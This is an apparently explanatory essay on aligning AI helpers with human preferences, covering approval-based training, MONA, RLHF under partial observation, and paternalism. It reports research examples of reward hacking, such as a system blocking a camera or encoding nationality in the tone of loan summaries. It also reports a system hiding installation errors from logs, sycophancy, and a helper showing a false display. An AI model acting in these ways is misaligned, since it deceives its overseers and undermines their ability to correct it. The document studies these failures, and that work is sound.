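In the comments under *Policy Alignment*, Shah put a dilemma to Demski about a helper that does what the person would want. If the helper copies the person's policy, it can't exceed human intelligence. If it explains its plans until the person approves of them, the explanation has changed what the person believes or wants, so the helper is aligned to something it can manipulate. Shah normally expected an AI to outperform people by predicting the future better, and he thought Demski had given up this advantage by using the person's beliefs to judge plans.

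Demski partly answers this in replies to other commenters. A helper can do better than the person without having better beliefs, because it can search through more options. Suppose a driver has to deliver parcels to 12 addresses and wants the shortest route. They know every distance but have time to compare only a few of the about 479 million possible orders. A helper with a fast computer can compare them all, using only the distances the driver already knows. The driver can then confirm that the helper's route is shorter than their own by adding up the distances.

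In Demski's example, a person can write everyday management problems as formal planning problems and wants the solutions. The helper has a planning program that the person trusts to solve the stated problem without causing others, so it runs the program and reports the answer. If the person distrusted the program, the helper wouldn't use it. The helper can likewise use a forecasting algorithm if the person trusts its forecasts more than their own. Using trusted programs restores much of the advantage that Shah thought was lost. Demski admitted that people may easily be mistaken about which programs to trust.

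### Whether the helper can value "the right answer"

One commenter doubted that such a helper would report the answer. If it judges its actions by the person's present beliefs, it must judge the specific words it is about to say in the same way. The driver thinks any particular order of addresses has about a one in 479 million chance of being the shortest, so being told that order seems worthless to them. The helper could avoid this problem by treating "tell me the right answer" as a single action, which the driver would value highly. But then it could presumably also treat "do the right thing" as a single action, which would bring back the unrestrained pursuit of utility that Demski wanted to avoid.

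The objection fails when the answer comes from a method the person trusts. Demski's formula specifies what the helper should do in a particular epistemic state, which includes the planner's output. A driver who thinks the planner is right 95 per cent of the time would, on seeing its route, give that route a 95 per cent chance of being the shortest. "Do the right thing" is different because it doesn't specify a method. To decide how much they would like it, the driver would have to ask how the helper works out what is right, and their trust in that method would limit what they let the helper do.

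The objection does hold when the person can't follow the reasoning behind an answer and has no reason to trust the method that produced it. The theory also has a gap, because Demski's formula assumes a perfectly rational person, who would already have worked out the shortest route. Real people benefit from the helper's search because they can't work out everything that follows from what they know, and the formula doesn't describe their beliefs. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the helper could do what he claimed, but the thread doesn't contain one.

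### Persuasion judged in advance

Judging actions by the person's current beliefs and utilities also helps with the other half of Shah's dilemma. Suppose the person thinks the earlier plan, which gains 100 or loses 1,000, is 80 per cent likely to be good. The helper can give a full explanation, which lets the person find out whether the plan is good, or a sales pitch, which persuades them whether it is good or not.

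| The helper gives | Chance that the person agrees | Expected value by the person's present beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| A full explanation | 80% | +80 |
| A sales pitch | 100% | −120 |

A helper that tries to maximise later agreement gives the sales pitch, while one that follows the person's present preferences gives the explanation. The person can still change their mind, and can want to hear evidence that would change it, but they judge beforehand whether a way of changing it is acceptable.

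This protects only people who know how easily a pitch could fool them. Someone who wrongly believes they would see through any bad argument expects 80 from the pitch as well, so their present preferences give the helper no reason to avoid it. Another commenter wanted an AI that does whatever leaves them happiest with the state of the world afterwards. Such an AI would not be limited by their foresight, but the commenter conceded that this approach has problems when the AI's actions change their preferences.

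### Act-based agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the term "act-based agents" for three kinds of helper that need no view of a person's ultimate goals. An approval-directed agent takes the action the person would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action the person would tell it to take. A narrow value learner takes the action the person would prefer, based on their short-term, practical preferences.

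Christiano illustrated narrow and broad preferences with a machine choosing a chess move. A person's preferences might run from narrow to broad: thinking that castling looks best, wanting to keep a bishop, to win the game, to have people respect their research team, or to live a fulfilling life. Even narrower preferences would concern the reasoning steps the machine uses to choose its move. Christiano acknowledged that he couldn't say exactly what separates narrow preferences from broad ones, or at what point mistakes about them become dangerous.

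Two of these designs can play chess better than the person without a theory of the person's ultimate goals. People can often recognise a good move they would never have found, so an approval-directed agent can search for one. A narrow value learner that knows the person wants to keep the bishop can use its own skill to keep it. But Christiano thought all three designs shared the drawback of having only as much foresight as the person. If a sacrifice wins the game twenty moves later and the person can't see why, they won't approve of it.

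He thought people could keep up well enough to make this tolerable. A person might take several days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. They could delegate the judgement to people they trust, or use other act-based agents to help them. He meant this arrangement to last only until people had far greater abilities than they have today.

Christiano also expected these helpers to be safe even if they understood people poorly. A helper needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that someone won't approve of being killed. A helper with a roughly correct model of people would also predict that they want it to ask them questions and not manipulate them, and their answers would improve the model.

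According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict people might generalise wrongly. It might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, using a notion of utility slightly different from theirs, and then do something irreversible on that basis. Christiano replied that this would clearly be a bad prediction of what people approve of, so the question is how hard it would be for the system to notice the mistake. He granted that the mistake might seem obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans.

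Christiano's reply works better for a helper that acts much as people do than for one that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, a difference Ryan Carey raised in response. Suppose one possible action in a million is disastrous, but the helper's model wrongly predicts more approval for it than for any good action. A helper that picks one action at random has a one in a million chance of disaster. If it instead compares ten million random actions and takes the best-rated, it will almost certainly choose a disastrous one. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching for the highest rating makes the helper more likely to choose an action the model has overrated.

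Jessica Taylor's 2015 proposal, quantilisation, is a compromise. If the helper picks at random from the best-rated 1 per cent of actions, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. The helper performs somewhat less well, and the designer has to decide how large a fraction to draw from. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a reason to limit how hard a helper searches for approval, but it doesn't show that approval is a bad target.

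### Amplification

Amplification is Christiano's way of raising the person's foresight along with the helper's. It works in rounds.

1. The person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current helper answer these, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train a new helper to give, by itself, the answers that the person and the copies gave together. This step is called distillation.
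4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new helper.

Suppose everyone spends ten minutes on a question and can pass parts of it to ten others. After three levels of delegation, the person's answer draws on 1,111 pieces of work, or about 185 hours. A helper that imitates this arrangement can outperform the person working alone, even though each piece is something the person could have done or checked.

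A commenter on *Policy Alignment* suggested this as an example of a system much like Demski's that could do things people can't, such as become very good at chess or Go. Demski agreed there were interesting connections. The person approves of each step for reasons they understand, and the extra ability comes from the number of steps.

Errors can build up, though. If each of the 1,111 pieces is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the answer needs all of them, it is right only about a third of the time. People can reduce this by checking the pieces as they combine them, but a copy that gives convincing but wrong answers can still mislead them. Amplification also assumes that hard problems break into parts a person can judge without understanding the whole. That is plausible for auditing accounts, but much less so for a chess sacrifice that baffles experts.

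### Approving each step before seeing the result

Shah later worked on MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that trains a system on human judgement. He and his colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it as a way to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

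Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for the total reward it leads to. MONA chooses it only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$:

$$\text{ordinary: }\max_{a_t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r(s_k,a_k)\Big],\qquad\text{MONA: }\max_{a_t}\;\big[r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only where the overseer can understand how each step helps.

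A small example shows how this differs from copying. A person's usual first step leads to a total reward of 10. A second option, which they never noticed, would let them reach 14. A third leads to an unfamiliar situation where they would get only 4 but an expert machine could get 30. A system that copies the person gets 10. A system trained by MONA gets 14 if the overseer rates each step by how well the person would do afterwards, and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning gets 30. If the reward perfectly measures what people want, using MONA loses 16 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the 30 might come from a fault in the measure, and the person may be unable to tell.

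Farquhar and colleagues proved that, given this kind of approval and perfect optimisation, MONA does at least as well as imitating the overseer. So a system can depend on a person's judgement without being limited to what that person would do, a limit that was half of Shah's dilemma.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, performed two-step tasks.

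| Task | Possible cheat | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write correct tests that are too easy | High training score, poor programs | Lower training score, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Better decisions than should be possible without nationality | About the best decisions possible without it |
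| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one |

The loan data were artificial. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but it matched whether their income exceeded their expenses only 70 per cent of the time. A second model checked for any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the summaries stopped mentioning it but changed in tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary called her debt-to-income ratio very low. When it described her as English but was otherwise identical, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality made the ordinary system's decisions much less accurate but did not affect MONA's.

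It is less clear that the monitor taught the ordinary system to hide nationality. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the system still kept nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. They thought the model had probably been reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewarding the final outcome produces a hidden code than that monitoring produces one.

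Another result shows why the overseer mustn't see the outcome. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision using the summary, and the score of the result served as the summary's approval. The cheating returned, as the system learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the profitable decision. The same could happen if the overseer delegated the forecast to a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve of the summary without knowing why it was good.

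*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later examined the block-pushing task. Using the original team's released data, it confirmed that the system cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA. When the study replaced MONA's perfect overseer with a learned model of approval, the best version still showed no cheating, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. These were small pilot runs, and more training might close some of the gap. They do show that a system can avoid cheating by accomplishing very little, so the absence of cheating is not enough to make it a good helper.

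MONA reduces performance even when it works. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system that needed their approval for each move would probably never have learned it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought it was probably unnecessary while the risks were limited and people could probably still detect and correct cheating, but that it might become necessary as systems grew more capable and people failed to detect some cheating.

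MONA also doesn't solve the other half of Shah's dilemma. The system has no incentive to set up a trick that would benefit it later, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the system could explain each action before the overseer judges it, but warn that explanations can make it easier to win approval for a bad action. They also say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, because a single flattering answer can earn a high rating.

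### Ratings from someone who sees only the log

An overseer's judgement can mislead a helper if the overseer sees only part of what happened, even without flattery or clever argument. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings.

In the main example, an AI installs software on someone's computer, and the person rates its work after reading a log. The AI has already installed the drivers for a graphics card and can now either stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. An attempt succeeds half the time. If the AI tries, it can let the log record any errors or add a short command that hides them. Success is worth 11 in total, stopping 1, a recorded failure −4 and a hidden failure −5.

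If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the AI stopped or hid a failure. If they think the two are equally likely, they value such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| The AI | True average value | Average value as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries, and records errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the person's ratings therefore produces an AI that hides errors. When the installation works, the log shows a success. When it fails, the log is blank, which seems less bad to the person than an error. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation. The AI doesn't have to intend to deceive, and the person isn't being foolish, because a blank log is ambiguous.

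A more suspicious person can prevent this. If they think a blank is 90 per cent likely to conceal a failure, they value it at −4.4, which is worse than a recorded failure, so the AI records its errors. The AI switches to recording them when the person's estimate reaches about 83 per cent. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the AI should stop. Stopping leaves a blank log, which the suspicious person rates at −4.4, while trying openly averages −2.5. The AI therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This leaves the person 3.5 worse off than if it had stopped. The researchers call this overjustification. They proved that if ratings based on a fixed, partial view make a worse policy look best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

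Demski's preference-following helper would not hide the errors. If the person chose between the policies in advance, knowing what each involved, they would value recording errors at 3.5 and hiding them at 3. The training goes wrong because it uses the person's ratings of the logs in place of their preference between the policies that produce them. Lang and colleagues confirm that the difference between ratings and preference disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows the AI's policy exactly, since they could rate it correctly without reading any logs.

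One possible fix is to give the learning algorithm a correct model of what the person believes on seeing each log. In four test cases where ordinary training had produced the wrong policy, this produced the right policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. It failed in the example above. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI had been ready to hide errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the ratings how much the person values each kind of success separately. Some reward functions that fit all the ratings therefore still favour hiding errors.

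These were small examples with simulated people, built to isolate the effect. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models learned to mislead human evaluators who had limited time. Showing people more of the outcome before they rate it might help. Liang and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as a remedy for sycophancy, using simulated outcomes. But it conflicts with the advice from MONA, where letting outcomes affect the approval brought the cheating back. Which danger is worse depends on whether the system can influence the outcomes in ways the person doesn't notice.

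Approval has also proved misleading in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, a few days after its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

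Several changes went in together, so the case doesn't show how much damage the ratings did by themselves, but it fits the analysis of approval well. A user can like an answer that praises their plan without being able to tell whether the plan deserves it. The same user may object strongly to a model that praises every plan, but can say so only if asked about the model's general behaviour.

### When hiding something helps the person

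In the software example, the AI hides errors because its training rewards how its work looks. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a helper that fully shares the person's goals would ever hide anything. They used assistance games in which the person and the helper each see only part of the situation.

Such a helper has no reason to hide errors for the sake of its image. In one example, logging is off and an installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it would lose 0.5 on average, so they don't. With a log, they run it only when the installation has worked and gain 0.5 on average, so the best helper turns logging on.

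Suppose the person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the helper knows which will work with their other software. The helper can influence the choice only by removing versions from the list. If six are available and two would work, someone who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. A helper that removes the four that wouldn't work guarantees success, so the best helper hides true information about what is available.

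Emmons and colleagues distinguish interfering through a single action from interfering through a policy. If the person doesn't know why versions are missing, the shortened list contains less information than the full one. If they know that the helper removes only versions that won't work, they can learn something from the shortened list that they couldn't have learned from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the helper's policy as a whole doesn't reduce what the person can learn.

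The helper also doesn't need to remove anything if sending the person a message has no downside, because it can show the full list and mark the versions that work. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so the researchers expect the helper to still have some reason to hide information.

The other examples are more troubling. In one, a person is choosing between two computers. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, but only a little about the brand of processor. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so the helper would learn only the person's preferred brand from the choice. It therefore makes one machine look like a graphics machine, and uses the person's pick to make a more important choice for them later. The display is false, even though it serves the person's goals. The helper wouldn't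 need it if the two could tell each other what they know and want.

People's mistakes can also give a helper a reason to withhold information. For example, someone might have to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. A noisily rational person makes more mistakes when less is at stake.

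| The person reads | Chance of choosing the right setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| The manual, when the right setting is worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| The manual, when it is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| The manual, overall | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| The summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary is better on average, but only by 0.07, and only because in this model the chance of a mistake depends on the stakes. Someone who errs equally often whatever the stakes would gain nothing from it. The calculation leaves out the usual reason for preferring a summary, which is that a manual is long and easy to misread.

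Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that the person could see and another that only the helper might see. The helper could hide products but not describe them. When the person chose almost at random, the helper did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for the person. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted the person's own knowledge. The helper gained more from hiding products when it had more information that the person lacked, and hiding them only did harm when it had none.

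A person who notices that a helper has left something out can't tell from the omission alone whether the helper did it to help them or to look good. AI assistants already search the web and return only summaries, so such omissions are common. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they are withholding information and let the user override that decision. The driver with 12 parcels could still ignore the millions of rejected routes, and the person reading the installation log could ask to see the errors.

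## Acting for someone who knows less: paternalism and the rules assistants are given

An AI helper might shorten a list or leave something out of a summary to benefit the person, because it knows better than they do. Even if it is right about both the facts and the person's values, whether it may act against what they want is a moral question that better learning methods won't answer. Philosophers use the term "paternalism" for interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good.

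### Three mistakes about means

John Stuart Mill gave the classic case in *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought a passer-by may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and they don't desire to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, he thought the passer-by should warn them and leave the decision to them. He made exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

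Certainty matters here because no ordinary reason for crossing would justify a certain fall, so the passer-by doesn't need to know the person's reason. If the bridge gives way one time in ten, someone out for a stroll should turn back, but a doctor on the way to a dying patient might not. Mill held that only the person can judge whether their motive justifies the risk. This argument still applies to any helper that has to guess the person's utility function, but it is weaker against one that knows the function exactly, as Demski's formulas assume, because that helper knows how much the errand matters to the doctor.

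Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. Williams argued that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does and his belief would explain why he drank. On Williams's theory, a person's reasons come from what they already care about, after we correct their false beliefs and let them deliberate soundly. An onlooker can therefore correct the man's false beliefs but can't supply him with new aims. Williams accepted that someone has no reason, in his sense, to pursue what they need if they have no interest in getting it and sound deliberation would not give them one.

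In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the helper knows that it is in box B. Yudkowsky lists several things the helper could do, four of which illustrate the problem.

| The helper | Does Fred get the diamond? | What Fred loses |
|---|---|---|
| Gives him box A | No | The diamond |
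| Tells him where the diamond is | Yes, if he believes it | Nothing |
| Gives him box B | Yes | The decision |
| Secretly moves the diamond to box A | Yes | The chance to learn that he guessed wrong |

If Fred cares only about the diamond and would believe the helper, the last three rows have equal utility for him. Most people would rank them differently and would want the helper to tell Fred.

In all three cases, as in Shah's lottery, the person and the onlooker want the same outcome and differ only about how to get it. These cases are strong evidence against literal obedience, but little evidence for maximising utility over following preferences. If someone had asked the walker a week earlier, he would surely have wanted passers-by to stop him at a broken bridge, and the drinker would want a friend to knock the glass out of his hand. A helper that followed their preferences about its policy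 would also intervene, unless the walker or the drinker distrusted its judgement about bridges or drinks.

### Time to warn, and disagreement about ends

A warning changes the bridge case because it removes the mistake that justified the intervention. Someone who hears the warning and still steps forward either doesn't believe it or accepts the danger.

If the walker hears the warning but doesn't believe it, the passer-by still thinks he is wrong about means. The person in Demski's disputed plan is in the same position, since he knows what the helper thinks and disagrees. The passer-by can no longer claim to be doing what the walker would want if he had heard the warning. He must now claim that the walker would agree if he weighed the evidence properly, which is harder to establish and easier to abuse.

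A walker who accepts the danger has made no mistake that the helper can correct. A mountaineer, for example, may know that one climb in a hundred ends in death and still think the summit is worth it. A helper that agrees on the one per cent but disables the cable car to keep her at home is acting on a different ranking of outcomes from hers, rather than maximising her utility by its own beliefs. Neither of Demski's formulas allows this, since both use the person's own utility function. Anyone who thinks the helper should still stop her needs a theory on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

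Some cases fit neither description. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who refuses a treatment they need because they are afraid of the pain, even though they know it would serve their overall good. Wright argues that a theory on which people always pursue their preferences can only explain the refusal as a factual mistake, although the patient isn't mistaken about anything. An AI built on such a theory might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, then force or manipulate them into having it. Wright prefers an AI that models people as Immanuel Kant did, as beings who can set their own ends for reasons. It would respect the refusal first, and only then help the patient overcome the fear.

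Wright concedes that a preference-satisfying AI might hold back if the patient strongly objected to manipulation, but thinks it would then treat the patient like a child who won't take her medicine. Suppose the treatment is worth 10 to the patient, and being forced is as bad as losing 3. A utility-maximising helper would force the treatment for a net gain of 7, and would refrain only if the patient disliked force by more than 10. Wright thinks the patient's will shouldn't be weighed against the benefit in this way.

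A helper that follows preferences also runs into difficulty if this patient gives it conflicting requests. The patient might ask it one evening to drive them to the clinic the next morning, whatever they say then, and in the morning tell it to turn round. Demski's formula doesn't specify when the person holds the beliefs and utilities it uses, so we can't apply it until somebody decides which request counts.

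### The idealised adviser

On an informed-preference theory, what is good for someone is what they would want if they had all the relevant information and reasoned without error. A helper that knows more than the person should, on this view, aim for that. Peter Railton gave an influential version of the theory in two papers in 1986. He described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't realise it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagined a second Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. The second Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he craves milk.

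Railton's test is what the adviser would want *for the person as they are*. Someone who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but would want a version of themselves who didn't know the streets to carry one. If the theory used the adviser's wishes for their own life, it would imply that that person should throw the map away.

David Sobel (1994) questioned whether any single adviser could know everything the theory requires. To compare possible lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But the experience of living in a small religious community may depend partly on knowing no other life, and an adviser who has experienced a dozen others can't appreciate that. Sobel considered an adviser who tries each life in turn, forgets it before trying the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He doubted that the restored memories would let the adviser compare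 the lives fairly from a single point of view. He also suggested that an adviser with so much knowledge might see an ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati (1995) objected that so much information would change the adviser's character. A shy person who acquired the memories of a thousand careers and marriages would no longer be shy, and might not care about the same things. The original person would then have no clear reason to defer to the adviser, or to see the advice as a clearer version of their own view.

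Both objections are convincing for large choices about how to live, but they barely apply to the bridge, the petrol or the boxes. A single fact would change what the walker wants without changing who he is, so a helper can estimate with some confidence what he would want if he knew it. The helper can be much less confident about what someone would want after learning everything relevant to whether they should have children. Yudkowsky used the boxes to introduce a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, which is far harder to estimate than which box someone would want.

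Railton's theory is also about what is good for a person, so someone can accept it and still deny that a helper may impose the adviser's recommendation. The adviser might even want Lonnie to make the decision himself, so that he learns to recognise dehydration.

### Judging a choice before and after the facts are in

Welfare economists face a version of this question when people choose under uncertainty. They can judge a choice *ex ante*, by the chooser's own beliefs at the time, or *ex post*, by what the choice leads to. A policymaker who takes the ex post view can't know the results in advance, so they use the best probabilities available and the chooser's utilities for each outcome.

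Suppose a homeowner can buy flood insurance for 300 dollars a year. A flood would cost 10,000 dollars, which the policy would cover in full, and each dollar matters equally to the owner. The owner thinks the chance of a flood this year is 1 per cent, but good local records support an estimate of 5 per cent.

| Basis for judging the insurance | Chance of a flood | Value of the insurance |
|---|---|---|
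| The owner's beliefs (ex ante) | 1% | −200 |
| The best available beliefs (ex post, before the year begins) | 5% | +200 |
| What happened, if there was no flood | 0% | −300 |
| What happened, if there was a flood | 100% | +9,700 |

A utility-maximising helper uses the second row and buys the insurance. A preference-following helper starts from the first row, but it also asks what the owner would make of the records. If they would raise their estimate above 3 per cent on seeing them, they would want the insurance and both helpers buy it. If the owner would dismiss the records, only the utility-maximising helper buys. (The last two rows can't guide either helper, and they explain why results alone are a poor way to judge advice. In 19 years out of 20, the insurance looks like a waste of money.)

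The ex ante view has a weakness even when nobody knows better. Two neighbours support opposing teams, and each is 80 per cent sure that their own will win. They bet each other 100 dollars, and each pays a bookmaker 5. Each expects to gain 55 dollars, so on the ex ante view the bet is good for both of them. Yet together they are certain to lose 10 dollars, which an observer can see without knowing anything about football. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, since the two agree to the bet only because they hold beliefs that can't both be right. A helper that served both neighbours by following each one's preferences would place the bet.

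This is a fair objection to treating everyone's beliefs as final, but it doesn't justify stopping the bet. The neighbours may enjoy it, and pointing out the bookmaker's fee would interfere less. The ex post view also has a weakness, because it lets whoever supplies the "best available" probabilities overrule the chooser, who often has no way to check them.

### If people don't maximise utility

All these approaches assume that the person has a utility function, or at least settled preferences that information would reveal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption. They argue against four claims that most alignment research relies on: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that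 an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Some of their points concern human error. People settle for good enough options, react to how someone frames a choice, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. The noisily rational model doesn't describe these patterns well. The deeper objection applies even to people who make no errors. Values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Someone choosing between moving near her grandchildren and staying near her friends may find neither better. If a utility function scored the two options equally, adding 500 dollars to one would make it score higher, but she would probably be just as undecided as before.

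Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a person may have no preference about a choice until they consider it. Once formed, the preference may change with time and context. If a woman hasn't yet thought about moving, there may be no fact about what she truly wants, and so nothing for the helper to discover. A helper that moved her closer to her grandchildren based on a prediction would have made the decision for her.

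This affects both of Demski's aims. The paper proposes instead that we align an AI with standards for its role, as we judge a lawyer or a nurse by standards for theirs. Under this proposal, a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in it should help negotiate what that means. The researchers describe their work as a critical review and a research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

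The proposal is attractive for cases like the move, where a good assistant would help the woman think and leave the decision to her. It still leaves the original question open, because the people who negotiate the standard have to decide what a good assistant does when it knows that the bridge is out. The objection is weakest where the stakes are simplest, because we can know that Fred prefers a diamond to an empty box without having a complete utility function.

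### What informed people do for uninformed ones

Experiments can show what standard people apply when they know more. For two studies in *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 14,000 people from the general US population, whom they called spectators. In the first, 8,004 spectators each made one decision for a stranger who was about to receive a bonus.

The stranger could take a safe 4 dollars or a gamble with equal chances of paying 10 dollars or nothing. The stranger wanted the gamble because of a mistake about its odds, and would have preferred the safe payment if given the correct odds. The researchers told the spectator all of this. It was true, because they had asked strangers to choose both with and without clear information, and used only those who switched to the safe payment when the information was clear. They carried out one in five of the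 spectators' decisions.

Half the spectators could tell the stranger the correct odds or do nothing. The other half could impose the safe payment or do nothing, and had no way to explain. The researchers also varied the reason for the mistake.

| Why the stranger was wrong | Informed the stranger, when they could | Imposed the safe payment, when they could |
|---|---|---|
| They had miscalculated | 85.9% | 33.5% |
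| They had received false information | 87.5% | 30.0% |

The rest left the stranger alone. They made up about one in seven of the spectators who could have informed the stranger and two in three of those who could only have imposed the safe payment. Either intervention left the stranger with the safe payment, so the two columns would have matched if spectators had cared only about the result. Whether the mistake was the stranger's own fault made little difference. Republicans and other spectators behaved much alike. The researchers take this as a hint that political disputes about paternalism may be mostly about whether policies work.

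The spectators who could only impose or do nothing were in almost the same position as Shah's helper. They knew the facts and what the stranger would want if informed, but couldn't explain. Most of them still didn't act. Respect for freedom is only part of the explanation. The gamble was worth 5 dollars on average, and some spectators may have thought it the better choice. In the second study, Bartling and colleagues had one group pick the stranger's payment, so the stranger had no choice to respect. About 70 per cent picked the safe payment. Comparing the groups implies that about half of those who thought the safe payment better were willing to impose it.

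The researchers estimated from these figures that 35.4 per cent of people do whatever serves the stranger's own preferences, by force if necessary. Another 17.5 per cent look only at the stranger's welfare but judge it differently from the stranger, so they do nothing. About a third (34.4 per cent) agree with the stranger about what is good for the stranger, and will inform them but not restrict their choice. The remaining 13 per cent or so fit none of these groups. On the researchers' assumptions, they would give the stranger the correct odds even though they themselves think the gamble is better.

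The stakes were a few dollars, and people might be much more willing to intervene if the mistake could kill someone. The spectators also took away a choice that the stranger was about to make personally, whereas Shah's helper would buy a ticket that the person wasn't going to buy.

In those studies the stranger was wrong about the odds. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) looked at disagreement about values, with students as participants. Some students, called choice architects, decided which options were available to another participant, the chooser. Each option combined an immediate payment with another six months later, and options that paid more immediately paid less in total. The architect could allow one, two or all three options. Architects could also write the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so an architect who merely thought they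 had useful information could pass it on without removing any options.

Many architects still removed options. When the patient choice was nothing now and 15 later, 15 per cent of architects withheld the option of 2 now and 9 later, and 31 per cent withheld 4 now and 2 later. They mostly believed that these restrictions helped the chooser. They imposed slightly more patience when all the payments lay in the future, so they weren't just protecting people from the pull of immediate money. They also took some account of what the chooser wanted, restricting people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it much more than people who were content to be impatient.

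The more patient architects were with their own money, the more patience they required of the chooser. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the architects were promoting their own ideals, since people guarding others against temptations they give in to themselves would show the opposite pattern. The architects also wrongly expected choosers to resemble them. As a result, although patient architects set stricter limits, they expected those limits to restrict choosers no more often than impatient architects expected theirs to. The pattern extended to real policies, as lighter drinkers were more supportive of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

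A helper that learns from people when to intervene could pick up this bias and enforce its trainers' idea of a sensible life, while everyone involved sincerely believed it was serving the user. The results of Bartling and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard, which is for the helper to inform people and leave their options open. It then does little damage if it is wrong about what is good for them.

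### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how they want their assistants to treat a user who may be making a mistake. Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it also uses to train them. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revises often.

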